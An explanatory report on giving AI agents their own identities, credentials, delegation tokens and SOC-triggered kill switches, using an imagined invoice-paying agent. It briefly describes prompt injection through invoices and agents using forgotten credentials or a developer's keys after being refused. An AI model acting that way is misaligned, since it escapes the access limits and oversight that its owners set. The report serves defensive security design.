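# Identities and Kill Switches for AI Agents in Organisations

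## Accounts, credentials, agents and security operations centres

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. An agent connects to other software and acts there itself, whereas a chatbot writes a reply and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published this guidance with other cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

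An agent needs access to a company's systems to work there. The quick way to provide it is to lend the agent an employee's login, which was already common when *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warned against it. Organisations have started to give each agent its own account, so that staff can trace what it did and withdraw its access without locking anyone else out. A related proposal would have the security operations centre (SOC) stop an agent, by hand or automatically, when its behaviour looks wrong. The SOC is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and faults. Some organisations go further and manage agents as part of the workforce, under the name "digital labour".

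At an imaginary company, Alice works in accounts payable, and an agent pays invoices for her. It reads each invoice from a shared mailbox, finds the matching purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details and sends an instruction to the payment system. Ten copies of the agent, called instances, run at once. Together they make five calls (requests from one program to another) a second to company systems. No human will look at most of these 18,000 calls an hour.

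### How a system checks a request

When a request reaches the payment system, the system first needs a name to look up, and providing that name is called identification. The *Glossary* that accompanies NIST's digital identity guidelines defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity in a given context and never to another. Alice identifies herself when she types her user name.

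Anyone can type Alice's user name, so the system also requires her password and a code from her phone. This step, called authentication, shows that the person logging in controls the password and phone that the company has linked to Alice's account. A successful login opens a session, and the system treats further requests in that session as hers until it ends.

Authorisation is the decision to allow or refuse a particular action. For example, Alice is allowed to approve an invoice for $5,000 but not to change a supplier's bank details.

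Authentication and authorisation are easy to confuse, and with agents the confusion does damage. Authentication supplies the "who", as South (2025) puts it in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, but the service must still decide whether this agent may take this action, for this person, at this moment. An agent can prove its identity and still hold far more authority than its job needs. Limits set on the agent also do nothing if it logs in as a human user, because the system will apply that user's limits instead.

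NIST wrote its definitions with people in mind. Its glossary allows that a "subject" can be a device or a piece of software, but limits the term to natural persons in these guidelines. In February 2026, NIST staff took up this gap in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper asked the public what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. The forms that an agent's identity can take are still under discussion.

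### Keys, tokens and identity providers

A credential is whatever an account presents to prove its identity. A program cannot read a code off a phone, so it uses other credentials. Its account is called a service account. A nightly backup job, for example, logs in under its own name rather than the name of the engineer who wrote it. Many programs also have an API key, a long secret string that they send with each call to another program's interface (its API). An access token does a similar job, but a server issues it for a limited time and for a particular service.

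NIST warns that API keys do not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains the string can use it to call the service, and the key often gives access to everything the service offers. Many access tokens are "bearer" tokens, which also work for whoever presents them, but they can carry limits on what the holder may do. Developers also leave keys and tokens in readable form in configuration files and logs, where an agent with access to those files can find them.

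If every system in Alice's company kept its own list of names and passwords, nobody could keep the lists consistent. Companies therefore run an identity provider, a central service that authenticates an account and then confirms its identity to the other systems. With single sign-on, Alice logs in once in the morning and opens her mail, the purchasing system and the payment system without logging in again. South recommends that the services an agent calls also leave authentication and authorisation to a central server, so that administrators can govern the agent's permissions from one place. That server is also the obvious place to cut off an agent's access.

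Booth and colleagues list four identity and access standards they expect to use, all older than the current wave of agents. OAuth covers how a server issues access tokens and what those tokens permit. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to pass along the result of an authentication. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM lets administrators create, update and remove accounts across many systems at once.

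### Non-human identities before agents

A non-human identity is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. Companies have used them for well over a decade to run backups, build and release new versions of programs, and copy data between databases. In principle, these accounts are easy to govern. A programmer has specified what the program does, and it does the same thing every time it runs, so an administrator can grant exactly the permissions it needs.

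Organisations often leave old accounts and credentials in place. The security company Entro examined 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025 and found that 7.5% of those in cloud environments were between five and ten years old (Cabra, 2025, *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*). The median employee stays in a job for 3.9 years, so the people who set up many of these accounts have probably left. Of the non-human identities on Amazon's cloud, 5.5% had administrator privileges. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that the share of Google Cloud service accounts with access keys more than three years old rose from about 17% in 2023 to 29% in 2026, although the equivalent share on Microsoft's cloud has fallen since 2024.

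Vendors' published ratios of machine to human identities range from 35 to 1 up to 40,000 to 1, but the top figure looks like an arithmetic error. Sysdig (2025), a cloud-security company, put "40,000 to 1" in the headline of a press release. Yet the averages in its *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) are 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, a ratio of about 45 to 1. The headline figure presumably came from subtracting the two numbers, which gives 40,690, instead of dividing them.

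Even the ratio of 45 to 1 is uncertain. When Sysdig left out the 11% of organisations with excessive counts, the averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, or 35 to 1. The user count is also questionable. On Microsoft's cloud, an employee who opens Outlook, Word, Excel and a few other Office programs registers as seven users. Nearly 15% of organisations show no user accounts at all, probably because their staff log in through an outside single sign-on service. The company's claim that machine identities are "7.5x more risky" is similarly flawed because it compares the 60% of organisations with risky service accounts to the 8% with risky users, using a different definition of "risky" for each.

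Entro's own ratio, from a count among its customers, is 144 to 1. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109 to 1, based on a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers. It counts certificates, tokens and other secrets as well as accounts, so a program with one account, one certificate and two tokens could count four times. All three companies sell security software.

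It is safe to conclude that software accounts outnumber people many times over, but it is much less clear how many of them belong to agents. Palo Alto Networks reports 109 machine identities per person, 79 of them agents, which would mean 79,000 agents at a firm of a thousand people. That is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience of such firms. Neither Sysdig's averages nor Entro's ratio separates agents from other software.

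### What changes when software chooses its own actions

An agent has a model that plans, tools that fetch information or change something in the outside world, and usually a memory of earlier steps. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, say that much of the difference between agents and older software is in the workflow. Programmers largely fix a traditional program's steps in advance, while an agent can choose its steps as it runs, based on the task and what it reads.

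When an invoice arrives without a purchase order number, a conventional invoice program puts it in a queue for a human, as its programmer specified. Alice's agent may search the mailbox for the number, try the purchasing system under the supplier's name, or look through last year's payments for a similar amount. The company wanted much of this flexibility when it bought the agent, but an administrator can no longer list in advance the calls that the account will make. That makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the permissions its job requires. NIST expects agents to try several routes to a goal, to use tools and data that nobody had in mind, and sometimes to exploit forgotten credentials to gain more access. Old accounts that no one cleaned up therefore matter more once agents run alongside them.

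Instructions also become vaguer. A click on a button marked "Approve" clearly records what a person wanted. South contrasts this with a user who uploads a scanned invoice and gives a spoken command. If Alice says "pay this one like the last one", the agent has to infer the amount, the bank account and how much authority she meant to give.

The invoice may also contain instructions, since anyone who can send Alice's company an invoice can give her agent text to read. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in material that an agent will read, hoping the model will follow them. ASD gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

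Alice could not approve every step, because the agent makes five calls a second. Even at a slower pace, people who see a stream of permission requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Most of the agent's actions will therefore go ahead without anyone's approval, and people will generally have to catch bad ones through monitoring.

### How a security operations centre works

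A SOC relies on logs, the records that almost every device and application in a company can keep of what happens on it. A log entry might show, for example, that a particular account requested a particular payment at 10:42:07. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers these logs in one place. It then applies rules and filters to pick out activity that might mean trouble, as ASD's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains. One rule for Alice's company might raise an alert whenever the same account changes a supplier's bank details and pays that supplier within the hour.

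As well as fixed rules, SOCs can use statistical and machine-learning models to flag behaviour that is unusual for an account. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 respondents, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools for some purpose, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

Analysts sort alerts into those that are harmless, those worth a closer look, and incidents, which takes skill and some local knowledge. A SOC is often separate from the staff who run the systems, so that people don't check the logs of their own work, but this can leave analysts without that local knowledge. David S, a security architect at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *To SOC or not to SOC* that the operations team for a simple cloud service will probably recognise suspicious behaviour better than a general SOC analyst would, and that such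 services may not need a full SOC. His point also applies to Alice's agent. Her department knows that payments triple at the end of the quarter, but an analyst on the night shift may see only an account that has suddenly sped up.

A second kind of software, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), carries out some responses without an analyst. It follows "playbooks", which are prepared lists of actions, such as isolating a machine from the network, for particular events. The case for automation is speed. Sysdig reports that its users receive an alert in under five seconds on average, and that customers with its investigation features finish investigating an incident in under three and a half minutes. Those are a vendor's figures for its own product, so many SOCs will be slower. Even at that pace, Alice's agent could make about 25 calls before the alert arrives and about 1,000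 more while the analyst investigates.

The argument against automating a response is that a playbook can fire at ordinary activity. A false alarm that only wakes an analyst wastes a few minutes, but one that halts the invoice agent on the last day of the month leaves suppliers unpaid. ASD warns that badly tuned automation can significantly disrupt services, and advises organisations to make their alerts accurate before automating any response. Organisations seem to follow this advice. Sysdig's software can automatically stop a container (a packaged program) that starts running code it did not originally include. The number of customers using the automatic stop nearly tripled in a year, but most still prefer an alert alone.

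### From identity to stop

Under the proposal, the company gives the invoice agent its own identity, and the logs record each of the agent's actions under that identity. The SOC compares these logs with what the company expects of the agent, and any difference raises an alert. An analyst or a playbook then revokes the agent's credentials (withdraws them before they expire), stops its process, or does both.

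The Five Eyes agencies recommend that developers give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys and certificates, according to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*. In July, ASD (2026) also advised logging agents' actions and outcomes, setting alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour, and having a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

A fault early in the chain causes problems in later steps. If the agent uses Alice's login, the log shows Alice making five calls a second, the alert names Alice, and the SOC locks her out of her work when it disables the account. If the agent has its own account but all ten instances share it, the SOC can see that the invoice agent misbehaved but not which instance did, and disabling the account also stops the nine that were working properly.

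Companies are more confident that they can contain a compromised agent than their controls justify. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 91% of respondents believed they could do so rapidly, but fewer than half said their organisation monitored its agents' behaviour, and fewer than half said it had a way to revoke the agents' credentials.

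## What it takes for an agent to have its own identity

The invoice agent at Alice's company can access the payment system in three ways. It can use Alice's login, a service account shared with other software, or an agent identity, meaning a non-human identity that belongs only to this agent.

### Borrowed, shared and own identities

Borrowing Alice's login takes no setup, since she already has the permissions. But the agent's authority then changes whenever hers does. If the company promotes her and lets her approve invoices of $50,000, the agent can approve them too, although nobody decided that it should. If she resigns and IT closes her account, the invoice payments stop.

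A shared service account doesn't tie the agent to Alice, but its permissions were usually set for some other job. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team on a tight deadline that runs its new purchasing agent on an existing account with broad procurement permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details, which the finance system approved automatically. None of this requires a break-in, because the account already had the necessary permissions.

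When an agent has its own identity, an administrator can choose permissions for its job, and the agent can still act for Alice. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) separates an agent's own permissions from those it uses on a person's behalf, and requires credentials and logs to show the delegation. The coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, and staff of IBM, Intel, Google, Amazon, Meta and Cisco contributed to the paper.

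NIST reached a similar position during 2026. In February, Booth and colleagues were still asking how to identify an agent. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). By August, NIST wrote that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Booth's October post in the same series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), covers the systems that manage these identities.

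None of this is a standard yet. NIST plans a practice guide with working examples that its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) will build from commercial products. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as still soliciting comments ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI). The initial project will exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

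Companies that responded to a separate NIST request on securing agents also mostly favour unique, verifiable credentials for agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among them. Some of these companies sell identity services, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Practice is well behind the advice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These figures are second-hand, and the paper gives no sponsor or sample size for them. It also implies that the remaining third of organisations lend agents people's credentials, which follows only if the survey offered all three options in a single question. The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in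 August that the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Software, instance and task

If the company gives the invoice agent its own identity, it must also decide what the identifier refers to, because "the invoice agent" could mean the program, one of its ten running copies, or the run that handled a particular invoice.

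| The identifier names | Example | It lasts | Staff can use it to single out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Invoice agent | Months or years | Every copy of the invoice agent |
| Instance | Copy 7, started at 09:14 | Until the copy stops | One copy |
| Task | The run for invoice 20815 | Seconds or minutes | One payment and the steps that led to it |

"Software" can mean either the model or the agent. Otsuka and colleagues define the model as the trained artefact, and the agent as a model plus a system prompt (its standing instructions), tools and credentials. The invoice agent and a customer-service agent may run on the same model, but they should have separate identities because they have different jobs and need different permissions.

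Engineers have not always distinguished software from its running instances either. At a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, a joint session discussed whether an OAuth client identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, admits the field has been imprecise about this. She adds that not everyone in a transaction needs every answer. For example, the payment system may need to know which copy is calling, while the supplier receiving the money does not.

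A single paper from the Coalition for Secure AI has the same difficulty. The paper's summary recommends a short-lived identity for each agent, its main text recommends a persistent one for the agent's whole life, and its principles recommend one for each running instance. These recommendations fit together if the agent has a lasting name, each copy has a name beneath it, and only the credentials are short-lived. But the paper also allows "crews" of collaborating agents to share a service-account identity, which conflicts with its instruction to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of adoption. If a crew with a shared identity changes a supplier's bank details, the company can tell that the crew did it, but not which agent.

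### Issuing an identity, from registration to retirement

The process starts with an entry in an agent register, the organisation's list of the agents it has approved. The Coalition for Secure AI wants the register to hold each agent's identifiers and versions, the credentials it may use, its owner and contact details, its risk tier, and whether it is active. The owner is the named person who answers for the agent inside the organisation.

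The coalition's list has no field for the agent's purpose, which seems a mistake. Bradshaw asks for a "bounded mandate" as well as a named sponsor. A SOC analyst who sees the invoice agent reading personnel files can tell from a one-line purpose that something is wrong. Without it, the analyst has to find the owner and ask.

Registration shows only that somebody approved an agent. When a program starts up and asks for the invoice agent's credential, the company needs evidence that it is the approved program. Attestation checks what the program is and where it is running. A simple version looks at which machine the program is on and which packaged file it started from. A stricter version compares the code with a signed manifest, a file that lists the approved version and its cryptographic fingerprint (hash).

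If the check succeeds, an identity service issues a credential. The coalition advises against building credentials into the program's packaged file, because anyone who can copy the file would then have them. The running copy should receive its credential after it starts, and the credential should expire soon to limit how long a thief could use it.

Because the credential is short-lived, the agent has to renew it periodically. At each renewal, the company can repeat the check and refuse a new credential to a program that someone has altered since the last check. Renewal also adds a point of failure. If the identity service goes down for longer than the credentials last, all ten copies of the invoice agent lose access at about the same time, even though nothing is wrong with any of them.

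To retire an agent, staff revoke its credentials, erase its private keys, withdraw any authority it passed to other agents, and mark its entry as retired, but keep its logs. They should never give the old identifier to a new agent, because an investigator would later find two agents' actions under one name. Companies tend to neglect this last stage, which is why so many old service accounts remain after the people who created them have left. When an agent's owner leaves, it makes sense to check whether anyone still needs the agent.

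The coalition bases how strict these steps should be on what an agent can do and how much damage it could cause. An agent that answers common questions from public documents needs registration, basic logging and a narrow, short-lived service account, while one that handles payments needs the full set of controls, including human approval for some actions. The coalition also borrows NIST's identity assurance levels, so a low-risk agent may state its own identity but a riskier one needs a trusted party to vouch for it. However, NIST designed those levels for checking people, and the filings summarised by the Technology Policy Institute describe NIST's digital identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents.

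### What SPIFFE and OAuth prove

SPIRE is a program that issues the cryptographic identities that SPIFFE defines. An administrator first writes an entry that pairs a name with the properties a program must have to receive that name. The name looks like a web address, with the company's domain followed by a path such as "agents/roles/invoice-agent". The properties might be that the program runs on a particular cluster of machines and from a particular packaged file.

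A small SPIRE helper runs on every machine and proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider. When a copy of the invoice agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper without presenting a password or key. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process and compares that process's properties with the administrator's entries. If they match, the invoice agent receives a certificate and a private key, which last an hour by default. The helper renews them before they expire.

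A program normally needs one secret to fetch its others, and somebody has to store that first secret somewhere. SPIRE solves this old problem by letting the invoice agent start with no secrets. When the agent later calls the payment system, it proves that it holds the private key, and the payment system checks that the company's server signed the certificate.

The certificate proves that a process with the listed properties was running on a known machine when SPIRE checked. This proof is weak if other programs can easily match those properties. For example, if the entry requires only that the program run under a certain local account, any program under that account can obtain the invoice agent's identity. An attacker who controls the operating system can also defeat the check, because the helper relies on information from the operating system. SPIFFE authenticates "the container and not the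 content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, so the certificate remains valid even if the agent has just read an invoice with hidden commands in it.

OAuth starts with a record of the software that will request tokens, which is called a client. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools, uses OAuth for authorisation, so many agents will be OAuth clients. A developer registers the client with an authorisation server, giving the client's name and how it will request tokens. The server returns a public client identifier and usually a secret. Some clients instead register a public key and keep the matching private key. To get a token, the agent presents its identifier and shows that it holds the secret or the private key.

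That proves possession of whatever the server associated with the client at registration, but nothing about the code now running. If a developer pastes the client secret into a test script, the server will treat the script as the invoice agent. Software that runs on people's own computers cannot reliably keep a secret, because anyone with a copy can take the software apart and find it.

An OAuth extension lets software register itself, without a developer filling in a form. It has one identifier for the software, which should be the same in every copy, and another for the client, which should differ between copies. So OAuth can already distinguish software from its individual copies, if developers use both identifiers as intended. But unless the server requires a signed statement from the publisher, a program can register itself under any name. The server can then verify only that the program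 calling itself "Invoice Agent" today is the one that used that name yesterday.

SPIRE and OAuth can work together. SPIRE can establish that the approved program is running, and the program can use its certificate instead of a client secret when it asks an OAuth server for a token. The token limits what the program may do. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and related work as ready for use in authentication, but find that OAuth covers agents only partly because it handles one step of delegation well but longer chains poorly.

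### The argument for unique identities

There are two reasons to give each agent its own identity. First, an organisation cannot hold anyone to account for an agent's actions unless it knows which agent took them, and it cannot know this if several agents or people share a credential. Second, it cannot stop one agent alone unless staff can withdraw that agent's credential separately.

The premise about accountability is too strong for dealings with outsiders. If the invoice agent pays the wrong bank account, the company still owes the supplier, whichever copy made the mistake. The company itself needs to know which copy it was, mainly to find the fault and check what else that copy paid. NIST points to financial transactions and health records as areas that also require non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny what it did. Flanagan considers liability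 perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but notes that for some purposes a service may not need to identify them at all. For example, a website operator who wants to offer agents a simpler interface only has to know that a visitor is an agent.

Attributing an action to an agent is also not enough for accountability. Bradshaw's purchasing agent had no named sponsor, so even with a perfect log, the auditors could not have traced its actions past the program to a responsible person.

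Sharing a credential makes it harder, but not always impossible, to tell which copy of an agent made a request. If each copy of the invoice agent runs on its own machine, the network addresses in the payment system's log may be enough to tell them apart. Each copy could also label its requests with its own number. This would help with accidental faults but not against an intruder, because any program that holds the shared key can write any number. If each copy has its own credential, the payment system can check that the label is correct.

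A separate credential can mislead too, if someone steals it. An attacker who uses copy 7's credential will leave a clear trail that points to copy 7. For this reason NIST recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove with a private key that the token belongs to it, so a thief can't use the token alone. In September, NIST (2026) also published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

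Staff can end the process of copy 7 and leave the other nine running, even if all ten share a key. But they have to find the process, and it has to be on a machine they control. Ending it also doesn't stop an attacker who has already copied the key, or another program that copy 7 started and gave the key to. In those cases the company has to withdraw the shared key's access, which also cuts off every other copy.

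The argument therefore supports giving a separate credential to anything a company may need to trace or cut off individually, rather than to every agent. An agent that makes payments clearly needs its own. Five small programs that always start together, do harmless work and stop together could reasonably share one.

### Simple assistants, intent and unregistered agents

A simple assistant can probably use its user's identity as long as the user reviews its work before acting on it. If an assistant drafts Alice's emails and she reads each one before she sends it, she is the one who acts, and her name in the log is correct. A separate identity would add an entry to the register and probably give the SOC almost no new information. But once she lets the assistant send routine replies itself, the log lists her as the sender of messages she has never seen.

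An agent may act for several people within a single task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out, but the objection also assumes that it has only one user. If the invoice agent gathers approvals from Alice, her manager and the warehouse, no single person's login accounts for everything it is doing.

Another objection is that an agent's intent can't be inferred from its identity. Several readers made this point in the comments under NIST's August post. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another observed that an agent can drift from what its user authorised even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Otsuka and colleagues agree that proof of an agent's identity doesn't guarantee what it will do next, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

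The objection is correct, and it would be decisive if identity were the only safeguard. The Coalition for Secure AI tries to address it by adding "intent claims" to an agent's token, such as a statement that the agent wants to process an invoice and that the risk is high. A payment system could then allow an action for one stated intent and refuse it for another. But if the agent writes the statement itself, an agent that has followed hidden commands in an invoice may still state that it is processing an invoice, which is true in a sense. The coalition's fixed limits look more reliable, because they limit the damage without anyone having to know what the agent intends. Its sample rule lets an invoice agent make a payment only if the user is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

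A harder objection is that a register covers only the agents that people add to it, and an employee may connect an agent to company mail without registering it. The coalition recommends searching for unregistered agents at the start and introducing automated discovery later. It also recommends cautious defaults, such as read-only access, for unknown agents from outside the organisation.

Those defaults work only if a service can recognise an unknown agent. A service will refuse an agent that has no credential, but an agent that logs in with Alice's password looks like Alice. The scheme is therefore weakest against credential sharing, the habit it is supposed to replace. NIST acknowledges that users of consumer services will keep sharing credentials unless the secure path is also the easy one. Companies have more power over their staff than websites have over their customers, but many employees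 will still lend an agent their login if that works immediately and a separate identity takes two weeks to arrive.

Identifiers can also reveal too much about people. Flanagan worries that services could link the activities of a person's agents and learn what the person was trying to do. In her example, someone's agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and leaves time for a job interview the employer doesn't know about. Inside a company, the employer runs the register and reads the logs, so it can probably find out if an employee uses a work agent for anything private. A company can reduce the problem with outside services by giving them a token that proves the agent's authority without naming the employee.

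### Ten copies, a two-minute helper, a new model and a coding agent

The ten copies of the invoice agent are identical, but they read different invoices. If copy 7 reads one with hidden commands in it, the company wants to stop copy 7 and keep the rest running. If the fault is in the system prompt that all ten share, staff need to stop every copy at once. Both situations are likely enough that the company needs an identifier for the software and one for each copy.

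SPIFFE does not provide both automatically. The Coalition for Secure AI's example of a SPIFFE name ends in the role "invoice-agent", and ten copies with the same properties would all receive that name. Two copies on the same machine can receive the same certificate and key. To give each copy its own name, the administrator has to write a separate entry for it that matches something unique to that copy, such as its container name.

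The register should hold one entry for the invoice agent, and the logs should record which instances ran and when. If the register listed every copy, and each of the ten copies restarted once an hour, it would gain 240 entries a day and nearly 88,000 a year, and no owner would review a list that long.

Anyone who can copy a program and its key has two programs with the same identity, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying an instance to hardware. In the method the coalition describes, the agent runs in a protected area of the processor, which creates the private key internally and produces a signed statement linking the key to the code loaded there. An attestation service checks the statement before issuing a credential. A copy of the program elsewhere would not have the key. This is probably more than most agents need, but it may be worthwhile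 for an agent that moves money.

Suppose copy 7 receives an invoice in Swiss francs and creates a sub-agent to look up exchange rates. The sub-agent exists for two minutes and, at its parent's pace, makes about 60 calls. No person could register it in that time.

If the sub-agent runs inside copy 7's own process and uses the same tools, a separate identity seems to add nothing beyond a label in the log, because the two can read each other's keys. If the sub-agent runs on its own or reads untrusted web pages, it should have its own credential, with permission only to fetch exchange rates. The company can register the type of sub-agent in advance and let copy 7 create instances of it, each with less authority than copy 7 has.

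The credential also has to be as short-lived as the sub-agent. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, so the sub-agent's would remain valid for 58 minutes after its work was over. NIST notes that companies often run short-lived agents without realising that their credentials should be equally short-lived. But the log entries have to be kept for months or years after the sub-agent has gone, because any investigation will probably start long after that.

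When an agent gets a new model, it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. If the company replaces the invoice agent's model, the agent keeps its name, owner, purpose and permissions. But it may read a smudged invoice differently, or try approaches the old model never did. Whoever approved its permissions relied on evidence from the old model.

The Coalition for Secure AI handles model updates by keeping the agent's identity stable and recording the model's version as an attribute of it. That seems better than creating a new identity for every update, which would split the agent's history across many identities. For high-risk agents, the coalition also wants a signed manifest that specifies the approved model. If the loaded model does not match, the agent immediately loses the ability to take high-impact actions, and the mismatch triggers revocation. The main purpose is to catch an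 attacker who replaces the model while the agent keeps its credentials. But an engineer who updates a payment agent's model and forgets the manifest will also halt payments until someone signs a new one.

A manifest check requires access to the model's files, which many companies lack because they send requests to a model on its developer's servers. When the developer updates the model, the invoice agent's own code does not change, so SPIRE will issue the same certificate as before. The company can request a specific version by name and record the version the developer reports, but it cannot check that either matches the model that ran.

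The coding agent is the most awkward case because it often starts work under a developer's identity. The developer installs it on a laptop, where it edits files, runs commands and uploads code through the developer's account. NIST says this arrangement is common and that many developers prefer it. It gives the agent the developer's broad access and makes a central register hard to maintain. The coalition describes how an agent could use an engineer's credentials to change live systems and leave only ambiguous logs.

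SPIRE helps little here if its entry relies on the local account. The agent runs under the developer's account, and to upload code it may start the same tool the developer uses. The operating system can report which program started which, but the service receiving the code gets only the developer's credential.

Vendors have begun to sell products for this problem. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), a product directory, says that since October Aembit has offered personal agents an identity tied to the employee, with short-lived credentials that staff can revoke independently. It also lists a BeyondTrust product that finds agents on employees' computers and distinguishes their actions from the user's. Agent Security Index had not yet tested either product.

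A separate credential would let the code repository record that the agent, rather than the developer, uploaded a change. But the agent would not have to use it. The developer's keys are often in files on the same laptop, and an agent that is refused under its own identity may find those keys and try again with them. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with access only to what the task needs. The agent can then work on the project's files using only its own identity, because the developer's keys stay outside the sandbox.

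## Tracing an action back to an agent and a person

An agent's own identity is little use to an investigator unless the company also records what the agent did under it. Traceability is the ability to show afterwards which agent acted, on whose authority and within what limits. Suppose Alice's company discovers on Friday that a $4,800 payment on Tuesday was a mistake. Its staff should be able to show that copy 7 of the invoice agent made the payment for Alice, using a permission to pay approved suppliers up to $5,000.

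Tracing an action requires the agent to have an identity, but an identity does not guarantee that the action can be traced. The payment system may check copy 7's certificate, accept the payment and keep no record of whose certificate it was. Tracing also does not explain why the agent acted. The records may show that copy 7 paid $4,800 on an invoice for $4,300, but not why the model read a smudged 3 as an 8.

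Non-repudiation, or proof that nobody can later deny, is a stricter requirement. An entry in the company's own database will probably satisfy Alice's manager, but a supplier in a dispute has less reason to accept it, because an administrator could have edited it. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) similarly say that the records agents keep themselves can be useful for monitoring but are not proof to an outsider.

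### Impersonation and delegation

If copy 7 pays using Alice's login, the log records Alice as the payer. If it uses its own identity, with authority she has delegated to it, the log can show that her agent paid on her authority.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both arrangements. Under impersonation, the agent receives some or all of Alice's rights, and the payment system cannot tell it from Alice. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity and explicitly acts as her representative.

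A server can limit impersonation by issuing a token in Alice's name that works only for one service, for a few minutes or for a single use. This reduces the damage an agent can do, but the payment log still shows Alice's name. The server that issued the token may have recorded that the agent asked for it, so an investigator could try to match the times in the two logs, though this would be slow and error-prone at five calls a second.

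*Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by members of an OpenID Foundation group, reports that AI agents impersonate people in sensitive work. At private equity firms, AI assistants log in to email and document systems as partners of the firm to examine possible acquisitions. At insurance companies, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The response names no firms and gives no numbers, so it shows only that the practice exists. If a bad decision is made under an adjuster's login, neither the adjuster nor the company can prove whether she or the agent made it.

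Agents that operate a web browser are especially hard to separate from their users. They click through the same pages as a person and never call the interfaces where a service would check a delegated token. South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's.

### Writing delegation into a token

In a token exchange, a program asks an authorisation server to issue a new token on the strength of one it already has. Before copy 7 calls the payment system, it sends the server a subject token, which represents Alice, and an actor token, which represents copy 7. The server checks both tokens and decides whether copy 7 may act for Alice. Her token can help with that decision, because it can carry a `may_act` field naming a party that is allowed to act for her. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with contents like these:

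```json
{
  "aud": "finance-services",
  "exp": 1796122020,
  "scope": "payments.create rates.read",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent/copy-7" }
}
```

The audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token. The expiry time (`exp`) is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:47 on Tuesday, 1 December 2026. The scope lists what the holder may do. Each service defines its own scopes, so `payments.create` could mean payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers. The subject (`sub`) is Alice, and the actor (`act`) is copy 7. If the payment system copies `sub` and `act` into its log, the log records a delegation from Alice to copy 7.

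The actor token is optional, however. If copy 7 sends only Alice's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, with Alice as the subject and no actor. The payment still goes through, so a developer who leaves out the actor token may not notice that the log now names only Alice. Even when an agent sends both tokens, whether the new token names both parties depends on the server's configuration.

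When copy 7 starts its exchange-rate sub-agent, the server issues another token:

```json
{
  "aud": "finance-services",
  "exp": 1796121840,
  "scope": "rates.read",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "rate-helper-31",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent/copy-7" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and each earlier actor is nested one level deeper. Here, the rate helper is acting now, copy 7 acted before it, and the work is still for Alice. The helper can read exchange rates but cannot make payments, and its token expires at 10:44, three minutes before its parent's.

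### Why long chains are hard to trace

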